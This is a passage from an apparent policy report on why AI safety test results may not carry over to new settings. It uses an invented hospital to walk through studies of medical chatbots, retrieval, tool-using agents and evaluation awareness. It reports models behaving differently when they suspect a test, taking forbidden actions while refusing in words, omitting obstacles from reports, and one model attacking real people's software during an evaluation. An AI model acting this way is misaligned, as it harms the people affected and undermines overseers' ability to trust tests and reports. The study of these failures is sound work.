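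The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three causes. People often didn't know what to tell the model, small differences in wording led to very different answers, and the answers mixed good advice with bad. Two participants had the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. The model advised the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, and the one who called the headache "terrible" to lie down in a dark room.

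The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill themselves, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. A higher score on a medical exam would not show this, because the examiner has already chosen which details to include. The hospital in the earlier example would need to test its message assistant on messages from real patients.

### The format of the question and the answer

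Sometimes a result changes mainly because researchers measured it differently. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In that study, the model had to answer by choosing one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much these restrictions affected the result.

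In one experiment, five models received the same description of an asthma attack, 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times when it had to answer with a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

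A second experiment, with the original study's 60 cases, went slightly against the idea that free answers give a truer picture. Across four formats, the average accuracy of six models stayed between 78.7% and 84.4%, and it was lowest when the models gave free answers to messages in a patient's style. On the four clearest emergencies, the advice was not urgent enough in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% of those free answers. But every free answer marked wrong had recommended same-day care, which the graders counted as care within 24 to 48 hours, the second most urgent of the four options. Many answers also told the patient to check for a further sign and go to hospital if it was present, as a nurse on the telephone might.

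The format hardly affected the average, but it could change the result for a single case from complete failure to complete success. A hospital comparing its own error rate with a developer's should therefore first check that both used the same format and marked the answers the same way, because otherwise it may mistake a difference in marking for a difference in safety.

### Documents the model can search

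Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages before it answers. The hospital might connect its assistant to treatment guidelines this way. Trusted documents often reduce factual errors, so it is natural to expect them to make a model safer.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave a much larger share of unsafe answers when they had the paragraphs. This happened even when two other AI models had judged the paragraphs safe.

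| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | Unsafe answers with safe documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |

The first three models would have looked equally safe in a test without documents, but with documents, two of them were more than ten times as likely as the third to give an unsafe answer. In one case, a model turned a passage about how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading the police. An and colleagues suspect that requests to summarise sources are too unlike the situations in which developers train models to refuse.

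A follow-up gives less support to the idea that harmless documents alone make models less safe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions and controlled which documents each model saw. When one document contained the answer, the models answered between 41% and 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 6% to 26% without documents. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, harmful responses increased clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly for Phi-4, and stayed near or below their original rate for the other three. Documents on unrelated topics made the models safer than no documents did.

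Both studies used plainly harmful questions, which hospital staff would seldom ask, and neither included the leading models of 2026. Together they suggest that the contents of a document collection matter more than the presence of a search tool. A hospital's library may well contain dangerous facts, such as the lethal doses of common drugs, so the hospital should test its assistant with that library connected.

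### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Safety tests often count how many harmful requests a model refuses in conversation. An agent can also do harm by acting, for example by opening a patient's record without permission.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on different versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was ordinary chat, and another gave the model tools, such as one that retrieves patient records. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe action when it had tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

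Even the 10% figure overstates Command R's safety. The model used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every time it did, the action was unsafe. It also did not readily use tools for harmless requests, so its low rate partly reflects a general tendency not to act.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same pattern in six more capable models. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden actions in 80% of conversations, while the other five did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its conversations. In conversations with tool use, all six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's advantage might therefore shrink in a booking agent, which has to use tools to do its job.

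A model that refuses in writing may still have attempted the forbidden action. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had already attempted a forbidden action in 79% of the conversations it ended with a refusal, compared with 7% for Claude. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in seven models, where 33.6% of harmful tool calls came in the same turn as a refusal. In a small trial, training models to refuse in writing sometimes reduced harmful tool calls too, but it did not work well on every model.

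These experiments probably overstate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Most of Cartagena and Teixeira's scenarios were attempts to trick the model, and in four of their six fields they counted any use of a data tool in those scenarios as forbidden. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording as well as the tools, because the versions with tools named the tool to use. Even so, the results are a good reason not to approve the hospital's booking agent based on chat tests.

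### Instructions and other parts of the setup

The developer or hospital that builds a product also writes its standing instructions, and these can greatly change how the model behaves. Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences to each model's instructions that either urged it to check whether an action was authorised or encouraged it to use tools freely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 73% of conversations with the cautious instructions and 16% with the permissive ones. For Claude the figures were 95% and 74%. Standing instructions were also the main reason Claude Fable 5 did better on Anthropic's website than through direct access.

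The setup affects what a model can do as well as how carefully it behaves. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard setup, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). A test of dangerous capabilities that used only a standard setup could therefore underestimate the most a model can do.

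A fix in one product may be missing from another. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

However, setup does not explain every bad result. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit organisation tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that about one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit then said it had got comparable results on the website. Testers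 can settle this kind of dispute with little effort by asking the same questions through both the developer interface and the website.

### Safety filters in a specialised field

Some products rely on a separate filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four openly available filters on questions that would cause trouble for a financial firm, such as attempts to obtain confidential information. The filters caught between 7% and 22% of these questions.

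Much of that failure was predictable, since the filters were not designed to recognise financial misconduct. The results for remarks that could bring a company bad publicity are more telling, because the filters should have covered that category. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of problems a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

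| Filter | F1 score on its developer's test | F1 score on bad publicity in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The filter with the best published score did worst in finance, so a buyer who relied on the published scores would have picked the wrong filter. Those scores, shown in the first column, are not directly comparable because each developer used its own test. The definitions of the category also varied somewhat, though Gehrmann and colleagues think this explains only a small part of the drop.

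When descriptions of the financial risks were added to the filters' instructions, ShieldGemma caught 35% of the problem questions, up from 10%, but it also flagged about a third of ordinary business questions. Newer filters may do better. A hospital that depends on one should still test it on clinical questions, because a filter that blocks every mention of an overdose would be useless in an emergency department.

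### Models that suspect a test

Testing uses a sample of behaviour to predict the rest. A bridge responds only to weight, so an engineer who loads it with lorries can predict how it will carry ordinary traffic. A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a temptation that seems too convenient. If these signs change how it behaves, the results apply to situations that look like tests, and most ordinary use will not look like a test.

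Current models notice these signs very often. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and gave 43% of the model's audit transcripts a high score for this, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reported little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without that information, a hospital can't tell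 whether the published results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The results of the available experiments are mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026, on LessWrong) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 cheated at the higher rate with real users, a tester who saw only the lower rate would underestimate its cheating almost fivefold. However, peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial task.

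*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where the agents had met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for made a large difference, although telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. A false description of the test's purpose had the opposite effect from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

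The two findings may be compatible. The line peralice added told the model both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, so it may have worked the same way as OpenAI's descriptions of a test's purpose. The two findings also came from different models. But as long as the effect can go in either direction, a hospital can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to the test results.

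An incident in July 2026 shows why it is dangerous for a developer to dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a test because the model had concluded that nothing was real. During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

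A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use if the model may have recognised the test. The hospital could reduce this problem with a shadow deployment, since real patients' messages give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

### What does carry over

The relative safety of models is fairly stable across settings. In the study by An and colleagues, the three least safe of the eleven models were the same, in the same order, with and without documents. Gemma-7B moved up to second place with documents, mainly because it was poor at using them and often declined even harmless questions. In the follow-up by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Phi-4 was the safest model and Llama-3.1-8B the second safest, with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third place to last when a document contained the answer. A hospital can reasonably use shared tests to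 shortlist models, but the error rates may differ on its own wards.

The direction of an effect can carry over even when its size does not. Telling models to check before acting reduced unsafe actions in all six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested and all five that Gupta and colleagues tested. Such instructions cut the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe actions from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. A developer could recommend the instruction to every customer, but each customer would have to measure how much it helped.

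Fields of use show a weaker pattern. All six models in the study by Cartagena and Teixeira were safest in employment and law, but the order of the other fields differed between models. Managing computer infrastructure was Claude's worst field and GPT-5.2's third best. The paper's own figures therefore contradict its claim that the whole order of difficulty was the same for every model.

Safeguards outside the model may be easier to reuse. The same researchers added software that blocked forbidden actions and removed personal details from what the tools returned. The software reduced leaks of personal information for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under ordinary instructions. The models tried forbidden actions about as often with the software as without it, although the study could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points. If that holds more widely, a hospital could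 separately measure how often its agent attempts forbidden actions and how reliably the software stops them.

Known failures often carry over as well. A substantial share of the questions that drew unsafe answers from models without documents also drew unsafe answers when the models had documents. But some trick prompts that defeated a model's safeguards in ordinary chat stopped working once An and colleagues added documents. A list of failures found elsewhere is a good place for a hospital to start testing, though a system that passes every item may still be unsafe.

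Results seem more stable for clear-cut cases than for borderline ones. In the first experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the models recognised an obvious diabetic emergency every time, in every format, while their results on the asthma case varied widely. An assessor could therefore concentrate repeat tests on cases where a small change might alter the decision.

### Which changes matter most

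The studies measured different things, so the changes can't be ranked on a single scale. The order below is a judgement based on the size of the effect, the strength of the evidence and how likely a hospital is to make the change.

| Change | Measured effect | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public use the model, instead of researchers testing it alone | Relevant conditions identified fell from 94.9% to under 34.5% (Reuters) | Models from 2024, and participants who were not ill |
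| The model gets tools | 10% to 52% of requests refused in chat led to unsafe actions (Gupta and colleagues) | Fairly small open models, and wording that also changed |
| The standing instructions change | The share of conversations without forbidden actions varied by 21 to 57 points (Cartagena and Teixeira) | Mostly attempts to trick the model |
| The model can search documents that contain a harmful answer | Correct answers to harmful questions rose from 6–26% to 41–91% (Indira Saravanan and Fraser) | Small open models, and questions few staff would ask |
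| A general safety filter moves to a specialised field | F1 scores fell from 0.76–0.94 to 0.34–0.58 (Gehrmann and colleagues) | Older filters, and somewhat different definitions |
| The same tool moves to a new hospital | Epic's sepsis score fell from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 (Wong and colleagues) | Not a language model, and a different definition of sepsis |
| The model moves from tests to real use | All six models did better in real use (Hsu and Arnesen), but a hint of testing cut one model's cheating from 34% to 7% (peralice) | Few studies, and effects in both directions |
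| The answer format changes | Up to 100 points on one case, but under 6 points on average across 60 cases (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | Partly an effect of marking |
| The model can search related documents without the harmful answer | A clear increase in harmful responses for one model of five (Indira Saravanan and Fraser) | An earlier study found larger increases in other models |

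## Where category boundaries hide risk

Failure rates can differ greatly between contexts that share a category, and the category's name gives no warning when they do. A category can hide risk in five ways:

- People use a product for something its category doesn't cover.
- One tier contains uses that turn out very differently.
- Providers describe products so that they fall just below a threshold.
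- Minor steps add up to a serious decision.
- One approval repeats the same mistake everywhere it applies.

### People use products for more than their category covers

The FDA does not usually treat a general-purpose chatbot as a medical device, because its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, but many people use it for that anyway. According to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly visitors, and hundreds of millions of them ask about health and wellness.

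A developer might try to keep a chatbot within its category by instructing it to stay there. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this on GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each model that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, so it could support a health professional's judgement but not replace it. They also told it not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. In the same chat, they asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency such as a stroke, then posed as an intern who didn't know what to do and begged for help. They ran each model through five clinical scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each request.

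| Request | GPT-4 answers resembling a device's | Llama-3 answers resembling a device's |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| The intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates for emergencies. For the intern's plea, the examples lowered GPT-4's rate to 68% but raised Llama-3's to 76%. The rate for preventive care was zero, but Llama-3 began four device-like answers there before replacing them with refusals, and a user might have read them by then.

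Advice that crosses a legal line isn't necessarily harmful. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, and a chatbot that refused to tell a bystander to call an ambulance would be following its instructions but putting the patient at risk. But their list of recommendations includes Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for an opioid overdose, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement. It also includes treating a stroke with clot-dissolving drugs, which only a trained clinician could give. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a developer would have to show that they do.

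Some of the most dangerous uses make up a very small share of all uses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated three shares of users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of these shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The same calculation gives the third number.

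| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The message figure for suicide includes both explicit and indirect signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

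An assessor could easily miss all of this. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen messages would have about a 60% chance of finding none with signs of suicidal thinking, and might reasonably report that people use the product for homework, recipes and emails. Yet if the model responded badly to 1% of the people who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, it would fail 12,000 people a week. If a hospital's message assistant had 2,000 users a week and they resembled ChatGPT's, about three of them would show such signs each week. The number would probably be higher, since its users are patients.

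The estimates are uncertain and more than a year old. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures significantly, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag many harmless conversations. Clinicians who graded the model's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Medical device rules are the most exposed to this problem because they start from the use a maker declares. The European Commission's draft rule on broadly presented systems would take foreseeable uses into account, but it would put a chatbot in the high-risk tier without identifying which of its conversations are dangerous. A better remedy is to measure what people do with the product and test the rare, dangerous uses separately, with enough difficult cases to estimate a failure rate. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 challenging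 conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, but they show whether the product is improving where a failure would matter most. A provider should report the number of people affected as well as the percentage, since 0.15% sounds negligible even when it represents 1.2 million people.

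### One tier can contain very different results

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 produced quite different results, even though AI tutors look like a natural category. They have the same purpose, similar users and often similar technology.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) studied 1,763 students in 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone, where teachers built maths lessons around the tutoring feature of Google's Gemini. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who were behind in maths practised on the learning site Khan Academy and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some of 2,379 undergraduates at a US public university access to a tutor that was part of their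 course.

| Trial | Effect, in standard deviations | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | +0.26 | Maths test after about eight weeks |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | +0.06 to +0.08 | District maths test, per school year |
| Liu and colleagues, US university | −0.37 | Final grades, among sections of the same course |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move that student to about the 36th.

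The first two results may differ less than they appear to, because the 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone (0.03 to 0.49) includes the Tennessee estimates. The university result is harder to reconcile with the others, although the estimated loss across all courses was smaller, at 0.29, and statistically weaker.

The three trials tested different products, compared them with different kinds of teaching and measured different outcomes, so they can't show how one tutor would perform in three places. But differences between research teams probably don't fully explain the differing results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher, which found signs that a tutor helped struggling middle-school students and that one harmed university students.

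Dividing the category by level of education would not solve the problem either. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI improved university students' learning. Instructors in that trial designed their own uses of AI, including role-play and guided practice, around difficulties in their classes. The classes were mostly in applied science and technology, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked.

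The way people used the tutors may matter more than the students' age. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals, put students in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards, and 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours of use. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so the gains may have come from the practice itself. At the university, students with the tutor took part less in the course's online activities, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the tutor may have replaced work that would have taught them more. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, from an experiment with maths practice, that a tutor's value depends on a structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn.

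An average can also hide differences between students in the same trial. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior maths skill. If the average effect applies to an average student, a student who started one standard deviation lower would gain only about 0.06. At the university, students whose parents had not been to college appeared to lose more than others. A school whose students are mostly behind should therefore expect less than the average effect.

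The EU AI Act is the most exposed to this mechanism because it classifies systems by field and listed use. An AI tutor's tier would depend on whether its provider intended it for a listed use, such as evaluating students, and not on whether teachers planned lessons around it. Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that it protects safety and rights, and that a poor grade is not an injury. All these tutors might deserve the same level of scrutiny, even though results for one are poor evidence about another. A school that wanted to rely on the Sierra Leone result would do better to require that teachers play the same role they played there, especially as Google and Fab AI say that what they tested "is not a technological fix".

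### Providers gain by staying below a threshold

A provider can get below a threshold by making its product safer or removing a dangerous feature. It can also do this by rewriting the product's description without changing the product, which takes much less work.

Medical chatbots offer the clearest evidence of this incentive. According to Weissman and colleagues, the FDA does not regulate most language models because they carry disclaimers that they are not for medical advice. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* observes that the same tools would probably qualify as medical devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions, and that health professionals increasingly use them that way. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds the same mismatch between stated and actual use among the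 public. A few sentences in the terms of service can therefore spare a company a regulatory review, just as the word "wellness" can for a mental health app.

Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that despite its disclaimers, ChatGPT Health is already intended to diagnose people from their symptoms and refer them for care, so the FDA should treat it as an unregulated medical device and intervene.

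The evidence shows that a product can avoid review with the right disclaimer and that many products qualify to do so, but not that this incentive changed what companies did. A developer may write a disclaimer because it sincerely does not want patients to rely on its chatbot, and the warning may stop some of them.

The EU AI Act's categories may become even easier to exploit than those in device regulation, because providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption for minor tasks. For example, the provider of a tool that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim could try to keep the exemption by not having the tool make a recommendation. The tool could still list the provision most likely to defeat the claim first, and a busy official might treat it as the answer. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so there is no record of how often providers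 use such workarounds.

The Act's fines for deliberate misclassification offer some protection, and its register of exempt systems could help regulators choose what to inspect. If most providers of recruitment tools claimed the same exemption in nearly the same words, it would make sense to inspect those tools first.

Regulators could also compare a product's behaviour with its description. Weissman and colleagues needed only 25 answers per request to show that Llama-3 gave directions in 13 emergencies after being told not to. A pass would be less informative, since a product that departed from its description one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of passing 25 trials. But even a small test would catch the worst mismatches, and a provider could not pass it by changing its marketing.

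Another remedy is to reduce the difference in duties at the line. If a product just below the line had to meet a lighter version of the requirements, instead of almost none, its provider would gain less from wording its description to keep it there. This would also burden some harmless products, so it makes most sense where the line is hard to draw.

### Minor steps can add up to a serious decision

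Suppose the invented hospital connects three agents to handle patients' messages. The first summarises each message, the second finds an appointment, and the third writes to confirm it. A patient writes that her chest has felt tight since a long flight and that she gets out of breath on the stairs. The first agent summarises this as "mild chest discomfort, would like to see a doctor". The second finds a slot on Thursday, and the third sends a friendly confirmation.

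The patient may have a blood clot in her lung and need care the same day. No agent had the task of judging urgency, but together they handled her case as non-urgent. A hospital that tested each agent only on its own task might miss this, because the summary was fluent, the slot was free and the letter was polite.

Small error rates also add up along a chain. If each of the three agents independently loses an important detail in one message out of a hundred, about three messages in a hundred reach the end with at least one missing. A hospital that accepts any agent with an error rate below 2% would approve all three, although the chain would fail the same standard.

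This risk is greatest under the AI companies' usage policies, because their conditions mostly apply to the final advice or decision. Each agent in the example seems to qualify for one of Anthropic's exemptions, either for internal summaries or for carrying out a decision already made. The Commission's draft handles this better because it classifies the parts by their joint output. The hospital would still have to test the whole chain, from the patient's message to the final letter, using messages in which one small detail should change the outcome.

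A single conversation can change in a similar way. In the study by Weissman and colleagues, both models followed their instructions when asked about preventive care, then broke them in the same chat when an emergency came up. The researchers didn't ask about emergencies in fresh chats, so we can't tell from their results whether the earlier questions made any difference. But an assessor who tested only the opening question would have approved both models.

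Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, for signs that a conversation could weaken a user's control over their own beliefs and choices. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate was substantially higher for relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, the model wrote complete personal messages about sensitive matters, which users appeared to send word for word. Helping someone word a message is a very ordinary writing task, but if the model writes the whole message, it may also determine what the person tells their partner.

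Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and many people would welcome a well-written message. Their most useful finding for monitoring is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A company that judged safety by user approval would therefore tend to mistake riskier conversations for safer ones.

One remedy is to classify a conversation by the part that needs the strictest safeguards, much as federal agencies give a whole computer system the highest rating of any information in it. If applied before release, this rule would put every general chatbot in the top tier, since any chat might turn to chest pain or suicide. It makes more sense to apply the rule during the conversation, so that a product can begin with ordinary safeguards and move to stricter ones, or to a person, once the subject requires it. OpenAI already sends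 some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. It also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. A hospital could test whether its chatbot makes the switch by starting with a question about parking and mentioning chest pain ten messages later.

### One approval can repeat the same mistake everywhere

If a hundred hospitals rely on one assessment that missed a fault, all hundred have that fault. Compared with separate assessments, sharing one can make the worst case far more likely even when the expected harm is the same.

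Suppose the AI assistant at each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and a fault harms 50 patients before anyone stops it. The hospitals could use unrelated systems with independent faults, or they could all use the same system, so that either every hospital has the fault or none does.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients harmed per year | 50 | 50 |
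| Chance of a year with no harm | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 250 patients are harmed | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that 5,000 patients are harmed | Practically zero | 1% |

Each hospital faces the same risk in both versions, so a hospital that considers only its own patients has no reason to prefer either. The difference matters to the region as a whole. If one hospital has to switch off its assistant and falls behind, its neighbours can take some of its patients, unless they have all switched off theirs too. A good record is also less reassuring when the fault is shared, because twenty years without any harm would then happen about 82% of the time. With independent faults, such a record would be almost impossible.

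Buying models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than a buyer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but two models that both get a question wrong will choose the same wrong answer more often.

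Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is relevant to the hospital's ranking of applicants. They had 20 models score 60 CVs and assumed that each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but an applicant whom the models underrate gains little by applying elsewhere.

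The same research found an advantage in using one model. In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. But employers were less likely to hire the best candidates with a shared model. They did best with the newest model from each company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy mattered more than the loss of variety.

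A hospital might hope to catch errors by having a second model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose two models check discharge summaries, and the first wrongly passes 10% of the faulty ones and the second 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of the faulty summaries would get past both. If the first model repeated every mistake the second made, 5% would get past both, and the first check would add nothing. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, about 2.1% would get past both, which is about four times as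 many as a hospital would expect if it assumed independence.

They also tested the common advice to choose the second model from a different family, using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a hospital would learn far more by measuring the pair it plans to use than by checking that the models have different makers.

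Larger groups of models can still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that on open-ended maths and programming tasks, every model failed some of the same questions. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Such shared failures almost never occurred on multiple-choice versions of some of the same science questions. A multiple-choice test could therefore make a group of models look safer than it would be when writing discharge summaries.

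Shared errors can affect the assessment as well as the product, because assessors often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked as correct the mistakes it would have made itself. They recommend checking a judge's grades for each model against answers known to be correct.

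When nobody knows the correct answers, a consistency check can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as one that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. A hospital could ask its models whether a summary mentions a patient's allergy and, separately, whether it leaves the allergy out. The check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a good result doesn't show that their errors are independent.

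FedRAMP is the scheme most exposed to shared failure, because it exists to let many agencies rely on one assessment. The AI companies face a similar risk when they release one model to thousands of customers. Both can reply that sharing spreads corrections as well as mistakes. A company that finds a fault in a shared system can fix it for every customer on the same day. If each customer had a separate system, each would need its own repair, and some small hospitals might never make theirs.

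This reply is strongest if somebody finds the fault before everyone has it. In the example, suppose ten hospitals adopt the shared system first and the other ninety wait for the early results. A fault that appeared during that time would harm 500 patients instead of 5,000. Waiting would not help with a fault that appeared only later, such as one introduced by an update sent to every hospital on the same night, so updates need to go out in stages too.

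## How to build a category and test whether an assessment transfers within it

Suppose ten of the forty hospitals in a network have tried the same AI tool for drafting discharge summaries, and the other thirty want to adopt it because of those results. Someone has to decide whether the thirty resemble the ten closely enough, and the fact that they would all use the tool for "clinical documentation" isn't enough to establish that.

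The network could use the procedure below to decide. This proposal mostly combines methods that regulators and engineers already use elsewhere. No regulator appears to have adopted all of it for AI.

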